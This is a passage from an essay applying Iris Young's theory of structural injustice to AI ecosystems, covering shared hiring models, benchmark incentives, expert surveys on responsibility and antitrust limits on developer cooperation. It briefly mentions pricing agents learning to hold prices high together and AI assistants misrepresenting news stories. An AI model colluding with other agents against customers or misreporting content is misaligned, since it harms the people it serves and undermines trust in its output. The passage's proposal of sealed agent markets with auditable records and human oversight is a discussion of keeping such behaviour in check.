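Anyone who applies Young's theory has to identify a category of people under a systematic threat and show that ordinary, accepted behaviour produces that threat. It isn't enough that a harm is widespread or hard to trace. One way to test whether a harm is structural is to imagine removing all the wrongdoing. Suppose 1,000 families in a city lose their homes each year, 300 of them because landlords broke the law. If enforcing the law would reduce the total to 700, the 300 cases are ordinary wrongs, and the structural explanation applies only to the rest. But if homes are so scarce that protecting one family leaves another without a home, even perfect enforcement would change only which families suffer, and the total would stay at 1,000.

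The account must also define what counts as contributing, since the theory assigns responsibility to everyone who contributes. For housing, contributors might include people who bid for homes, lend money for them or vote on what developers may build, but not everyone who lives in the city. The account must also describe another arrangement that these people could bring about together, such as a rule that new buildings include cheap flats, and give some reason to think it would work. Estlund's comparison with an earthquake is hard to answer without such an alternative.

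Finally, someone has to check who knew about the harm and who could reasonably have reduced it. A city council that had known for years about families like Sandy's, and had money for cheap flats but never built any, would be to blame as well as sharing responsibility with everyone else in the housing market.

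## What would developers, deployers, regulators and users owe on this account?

Under Young's theory, developers, deployers, regulators and users would all have a responsibility to help change an unjust AI ecosystem, and those with the power to do so would have the most. But the theory applies only to injustices, and many of the failures that AI systems produce together fall short of injustice.

### Which failures are injustices?

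Young's definition of structural injustice requires a large category of people to be under systematic threat of deprivation or domination, and some failures of AI ecosystems don't meet it. Each of the nine users of the overloaded online service gets 9 when 25 was possible, but they all lose the same amount and none goes without anything important. The flood of grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health took up reviewers' time. Two self-driving cars trained on different rules could block an ambulance and cause a patient's death, but the patient could be anyone. Somebody should still fix these failures, and a limit, a fee or a common standard may be enough, without any theory of justice.

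The hardship fund is a less clear case. A longer queue delays every applicant, but a three-month wait does little harm to someone with savings. The tenant lost her flat because the wait came on top of a shortage of cheap housing. That shortage is the injustice Young described in Sandy's story, and it existed before anyone had an AI assistant. The queue would itself become unjust if it kept putting the same people last, which could happen if the council favoured polished letters and some tenants had no access to an assistant.

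A category of people whom employers keep rejecting is more clearly deprived in Young's sense, because most people depend on a job for the means to live and to develop their abilities. The category is obvious if a shared model underrates Black applicants, but if it underrates people who once played a computer game badly, they may have nothing in common except their low ratings. Young's theory can arguably cover them too, because Sandy's position in the housing market puts her in her category.

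There would still have to be many such people, and their exclusion would have to last. But in the pymetrics records, most people applied for only one job through the company, and none of the past applicants it tested was rejected by all its models. The case for injustice would be much stronger in a region where one or two suppliers screened applicants for most jobs.

The harm done by high prices depends on what people are buying and how much they can spare. If software adds 2 cents to a litre of petrol, a driver who buys 1,000 litres a year pays €20 more. If it adds 5 per cent to a rent of €1,000 a month, the tenant pays €600 more a year, and one who already spends half her wages on rent may fall behind and lose her home. Both markets could have the same flaw, but only the tenants would face the kind of threat Young had in mind.

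### How philosophers have applied the theory to AI

Most work applying Young's theory to AI is about a single system in an unequal society. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that AI bias is a structural injustice when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Lin and Chen trace it through the development of AI for health care, starting with the choice of problem. Money and data both influence which diseases developers work on, and US research funders spend 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, as on sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Most of the medical data used to train AI in the US comes from three states. Hospitals with few doctors may have to rely on the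 finished system even where it performs badly.

One of their examples is an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. *AI and Structural Injustice*, a draft handbook chapter by Himmelreich and Lim, builds its argument around the same case. The algorithm predicted medical costs equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so using cost as a measure of need gave Black patients lower scores. Himmelreich and Lim suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including distance from hospitals, mistrust of doctors and doctors' assumptions.

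The algorithm met its target and still did harm, but it was one model with a badly chosen target, and its developer could have trained it to predict illness instead. Lin and Chen describe a similar repair, in which researchers trained a system to read X-rays of arthritic knees using patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' grades. The system accounted for much more of the extra pain reported by poorer and Black patients than the grades did. Lin and Chen would answer that better training does not bring a hospital closer or change who decides which problems deserve attention. That is true, but it shows that the theory contributes here mainly by identifying more people who ought to act.

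Himmelreich and Lim explain how people can be on that list without being at fault. If you accidentally knock a glass of water over someone's laptop, nobody should blame you, but you may still have to pay for the repair. In their terms, you have *substantive* responsibility (what you are required to do) without *attributive* responsibility (praise and blame). They apply this distinction to organisations as well as individuals, and reject the view that only the state has to correct structural injustice. Most injustices are less simple than the laptop case, where everybody knows who spilled the water and one payment is enough.

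They also point out that small disadvantages accumulate. This applies better to shared hiring models than to their own example, since a single rejection is a minor setback but becomes a serious one when every employer repeats it.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel thought that everyone who can take part in public argument shares a responsibility to uncover problems, discuss them and make sure somebody has the task of solving them. Buddeberg is mainly concerned with the people who label data for AI companies, often for very low pay and under constant surveillance. Their conditions resemble those of Young's garment workers, but few AI users know these workers exist, and AI is much harder to avoid than cheap clothes. Buddeberg therefore gives citizens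 a responsibility both as users and as members of the public who can press for better rules.

Apel's idea would apply well to ecosystem failures, because it includes watching for harmful combinations of individual actions before they do damage. Buddeberg does not develop it that way.

Two other applications are closer to the subject of interacting systems. *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* (Robinson, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Young's definition to software. *Infrastructural injustice* arises when many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and the infrastructure they share produces harm. Every new product builds on an "installed base" of existing code, data and habits, and inherits its flaws. One example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In two earlier models, mechanical safeguards had stopped software errors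 from hurting anyone, so nobody had noticed the errors when the manufacturer left those safeguards out of the Therac-25. Another example is a huge collection of internet images, including scenes of sexual violence, that developers have used to build deepfake software and other AI systems. As in a monoculture, one flawed component can affect many products whose makers have never met.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, look at competition between developers. A benchmark is a standard test used to rank AI models. Companies use good scores to attract customers, so researchers focus on raising them, and work that the popular tests don't measure, such as systems for less widely spoken languages, gets little recognition. Branford and Kraft think most of the people involved mean well, but they class the result as an avoidable structural injustice, which McKeown defines as one that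 powerful agents could change but don't. Branford and Kraft therefore assign well-funded companies a greater share of the responsibility.

They have good evidence that the tests are weak. In a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half used a disputed definition of what they were measuring, or none at all. Their evidence that a few companies could change the system is weaker, and rests mainly on those companies' money and visibility. Some of their most striking cases also involve ordinary misconduct, which people can object to without a theory of structural injustice. For example, OpenAI paid for a difficult mathematics benchmark and agreed with its makers to keep the funding quiet until OpenAI released a model that did well on it.

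None of these writers studies AI systems that act on one another. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues do so in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), starting from safety instead of justice. They think that human-level general abilities might appear in a group of agents with complementary skills before they appear in any single system. They therefore propose that agents trade in purpose-built virtual markets, either sealed off from the ordinary economy or only partly open to it. These markets would keep records that auditors could check, track each agent's reputation and allow for human oversight.

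The fee on the shared online service changed the result without changing the agents, which is a small example of what such a market could do. But a market can run smoothly and still be unfair to people outside it. If its designers looked only at the sellers' profits, they might be pleased with two agents that had learned to keep the price at 20. Someone applying Young's theory would also ask who had a say in the design and who would be harmed by mistakes in it.

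### Who owes what in hiring?

Hiring is a good test case for applying the theory to an ecosystem, because the argument that it involves injustice is one of the stronger ones. In the example with three employers, a shared model raised the number of qualified people whom all three rejected from 1 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000. Such patterns might have been purely structural while nobody knew about them. They become avoidable if a supplier can look for them, as pymetrics did when researchers asked, and then finds them but carries on anyway.

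Young's four considerations (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) suggest different tasks for different people. The table lists applicants as users because they enter their answers into the system, although the employer chose it.

| Who | Present duty | Added duty | Ground | Origin of the added duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test and document their own system, once the EU's rules for high-risk uses apply | Test for people whom their model and rival models all reject, and share reports of failures | Power over the models, and privilege from selling them to many employers | An extension of Young's theory; Anderson documents how rare group tests are |
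| Deployers (employers) | Avoid unlawful discrimination, and oversee the system under the EU's rules | Tell applicants who supplied the model, and give some of those it rejects another route | Privilege, because they save on recruiters, and collective ability through trade associations | An extension of Young's theory |
| Regulators | Enforce rules that mostly concern one company or system | Measure repeated rejection across employers, and set rules for how systems interact | Power to demand records from everybody | Measurement adapts a method from Bommasani and colleagues; the idea of interaction rules comes from Tomašev and colleagues |
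| Users (applicants) | None, though they may sue | Pool their records and complain together | Interest in change, and collective ability through unions and campaigns | Young and Buddeberg ask those affected to organise; pooling records is an extension |

Developers rarely test models in groups. Anderson looked at system cards, the reports on testing that companies publish with new models, and found only one multi-agent test besides some basic ones in the card for Claude Opus 5. That test was the competitive version of the vending-machine simulation.

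Hiring models would need a different kind of group test. Three suppliers could each run their model on the same 1,000 applications from qualified people and send the decisions to an independent body. If each model rejected 100 applicants, all three would reject about one of the same people by chance. A count of 40 would show a serious overlap, and no supplier would have to show its model to the others. It would be harder to find 1,000 people known to be qualified. Suppliers could use people who later did well in the job, but somebody hired all of those people, so the test would leave out the applicants it was meant to find, those whom everyone rejected.

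Employers could help fill that gap. Suppose three employers share a model, and each asks a recruiter to read a random fifth of the applications the model rejected. If recruiters recognise 90 per cent of the qualified people in their sample, each of the 100 people the model wrongly rejected has an 18 per cent chance of getting through at any one employer. The table shows the average result, assuming that the employers choose their samples separately and that their recruiters' mistakes are independent.

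| Employers that reread a fifth of rejections | Qualified people who get through somewhere | Qualified people still rejected everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| One | 18 | 82 |
| Two | 33 | 67 |
| All three | 45 | 55 |

Young thought that nobody could meet this kind of responsibility alone, and the last row partly supports her, since more than half of the people are still shut out even when all three employers act. But the second row shows that a single employer can help 18 people without waiting for the others, which is more than she would have expected. That employer also gets a chance to hire good candidates its rivals have missed, and it would learn something about the model's mistakes. Its recruiters would have to spend time on this, much of it on unsuitable applicants.

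Telling applicants which company supplied the screening model is easier. An applicant who knew that one company's model had screened her for three jobs could look for a fourth employer that used a different supplier or no model at all. The information would help her little if different suppliers' models made the same mistakes, as language models often do.

Only a regulator is likely to get records from every employer in a region. It could then calculate the ratio that Bommasani and colleagues use to measure joint failure, and treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. But linking people's applications across employers would create a sensitive list of which employers had rejected each person. The regulator would have to limit access to the list, or employers could use it to reject the same people again.

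A regulator might also set simple rules about how one company's decision affects the next company's. For example, giving applicants the right to replay the pymetrics games after a month, instead of almost a year, would reduce the damage from one bad day even if no model became more accurate.

Applicants have the strongest interest in change but the least information, because each sees only her own rejections. The age claim against Workday shows that they can organise on a large scale. But they could answer Workday's argument about missing evidence far more easily if employers had disclosed which systems they used. Like Young's garment workers, applicants need others' support to do their part.

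Developers' employees may have more influence than either table suggests. Robinson and colleagues describe Project Maven, in which Google worked with the US Defense Department to improve how drones interpret images. Staff with specialised skills refused to build a security feature the project needed, and Google did not renew the contract. These few engineers, who were hard to replace, had a kind of collective ability that thousands of job applicants lack.

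### How experts divide the responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used three rounds of the *Delphi* method between September and November 2025. In this method, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then change their minds. For the risks they knew about, the experts rated how responsible seven types of actor should be, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

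For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high on most of them. People who are affected by AI but may not use it themselves mostly got 2 or 3. The experts also rated how vulnerable each group was. Users and affected people scored 4 or 5 for almost every risk, while general-purpose developers typically scored 3 or 4.

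The ratings fit Young's view that power brings responsibility, but give much less support to her view that victims share that responsibility because they have the greatest interest in change. One expert wrote that affected people lack the means to reduce the risks, and that giving them responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Young could reply that she asks victims to organise, and does not expect them to make the systems safe.

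We can't use the study to decide between these views, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. An expert who gave developers a 5 might have meant that they cause the harm, that they are best able to prevent it, or that they ought to lead. Young's theory depends on separating these, because contributing to an injustice is what makes someone responsible, while power affects how much they should do.

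Agreement was also weaker on the groups in the middle. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of this to differences over values that more data would not settle, such as whether companies that supply computing power should be responsible for risks from interacting agents. They also describe users inconsistently, as moderately responsible at most in the results but moderately to highly responsible in the discussion. Most of the experts (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America. The study is good evidence of whom these specialists expect to act, but a vote among specialists in AI risk cannot answer the moral question of whether those people owe anything.

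Saeri and colleagues consider the gap between vulnerability and responsibility unsurprising in itself. Airline passengers die in crashes that engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing. In aviation, compulsory standards and liability give those responsible a reason to protect everyone else. Saeri and colleagues think AI largely lacks such pressures.

### If everyone is responsible, will anyone act?

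Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can turn into an "accountability sink", where so many people are responsible that nobody does anything. Some applications of Young's theory increase this risk. Lin and Chen, for example, hold nearly everyone responsible for AI bias, from chief executives to ordinary people who use AI-based services or don't intervene in how companies develop AI. Someone told that she shares a responsibility with all of society could reasonably conclude that leaving it to others will make no difference.

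Lin and Chen offer a partial answer, describing the philosopher Robin Zheng's proposal that people should work out what to do from the roles they already have. An engineer should try to build fairer systems, a scholar should study how AI affects inequality, and a legislator should write rules that help both. Lin and Chen also make recommendations for each stage of development, such as checking whether the people a hospital will use a system on resemble those in its training data. These tasks are much clearer than "help to reform society", but several still aren't assigned to anyone.

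One way to judge a duty is to ask whether an outsider could tell, a year later, if somebody had failed to perform it. Duties to publish the number of people whom three models all reject, or to reread a fifth of rejected applications, pass this test easily. A duty to "engage diverse groups" is much harder to check, because a company can hold one meeting and claim to have done it. Applicants' duty to organise is also hard to check, since nobody can say which of them should have started.

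Competition may discourage companies from meeting even a clear duty. If one supplier published an embarrassing overlap and its rivals published nothing, employers might switch to the rivals. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same pressure can lead developers to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups that experts hold most responsible may fail together. They conclude that these two groups should keep the main responsibility and that everyone else should add further protection.

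The objection is therefore strongest against a version of the theory that leaves everyone to choose their own contribution. It is weaker against a version in which a regulator must require the tests, named suppliers must run them, and the public must press the regulator if it does nothing. This second version is narrower than Young's theory and closer to David Miller's view that particular people or bodies must have the job of helping.

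### Does the burden slide onto users?

Companies might welcome a theory that holds their customers responsible too. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that responsibility for AI harms is already shifting to users. Their examples include labels that would help people choose AI products with lower carbon emissions, and calls to stop saying "thank you" to chatbots because each reply uses energy. They also cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news stories 45 per cent of the time, while OpenAI advises people to check important information. In each case the developer makes the main decision, but users are asked to limit the harm.

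Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some responsibilities, and agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who submitted false citations written by AI. Their main complaint is that talk of personal virtue draws attention away from politics. They rely partly on climate change research that found that stories about individual choices and stories about the system tend to displace each other. It is still a guess that the same happens with AI.

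Barry and Macdonald's evidence from the campaign against Nike seems to point the other way, because criticism made shoppers more interested in factory conditions. But the campaigners were blaming a company, and the two findings are compatible if people get involved in politics when companies are blamed but withdraw when customers are.

Much of this objection does not apply to Young's own view. She wanted people to take political action, not just change what they buy, which is close to what Maitra and colleagues want. She would presumably not have thought it enough to stop using a chatbot. The objection is a bigger problem for Lin and Chen, who count merely using AI services as contributing to the injustice.

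It is also hard to expect much of applicants in the hiring case. A shopper can pay more for a shirt, but an applicant who refuses to play a supplier's game loses the chance of a job. An unemployed person sending out 25 applications has little time left to campaign. Considerations of power and privilege would shift most of the organising to unions, applicants who now have jobs, and recruiters who can see how the system works. A regulator that cited applicants' failure to complain as its reason for not collecting data would be applying the theory backwards.

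### Could developers act together legally?

Under Young's theory, rival developers would be expected to act together, but competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders took part in an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

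The suit's claims are only allegations, and public statements alone look like weak evidence for them. Four executives could each come to favour a slowdown without agreeing on anything, just as two pricing programs can each learn to charge 20. But the antitrust risk had already affected how companies talked about cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work could go ahead without one.

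Legal suspicion of coordination between competitors is justified. Customers often pay more when sellers coordinate, as they did in the pricing experiments, and a company could easily describe a plan to limit competition as a safety measure. The strength of the objection depends on what the companies want to do together. An agreement to delay new models would keep a product from people who want to buy it, as cartels do when they restrict supply, even if the motive is different. Sharing reports of failures carries less risk if the reports leave out prices, customers and plans for new products. The hiring test carries even less if each supplier deals only with the independent body and learns nothing about its rivals except how many applicants were rejected by every model.

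Companies would still want to know in advance which of these a court would accept. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but favoured guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with incident reports and joint tests, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It would help less with an agreement to slow down, because a regulator's opinion may not stop customers from suing.

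A legal requirement would avoid most of the difficulty. If a regulator ordered every supplier of hiring models to submit its decisions on the same 1,000 applications, the suppliers would not need to agree on anything among themselves, and none would lose customers by being the only one to take part.
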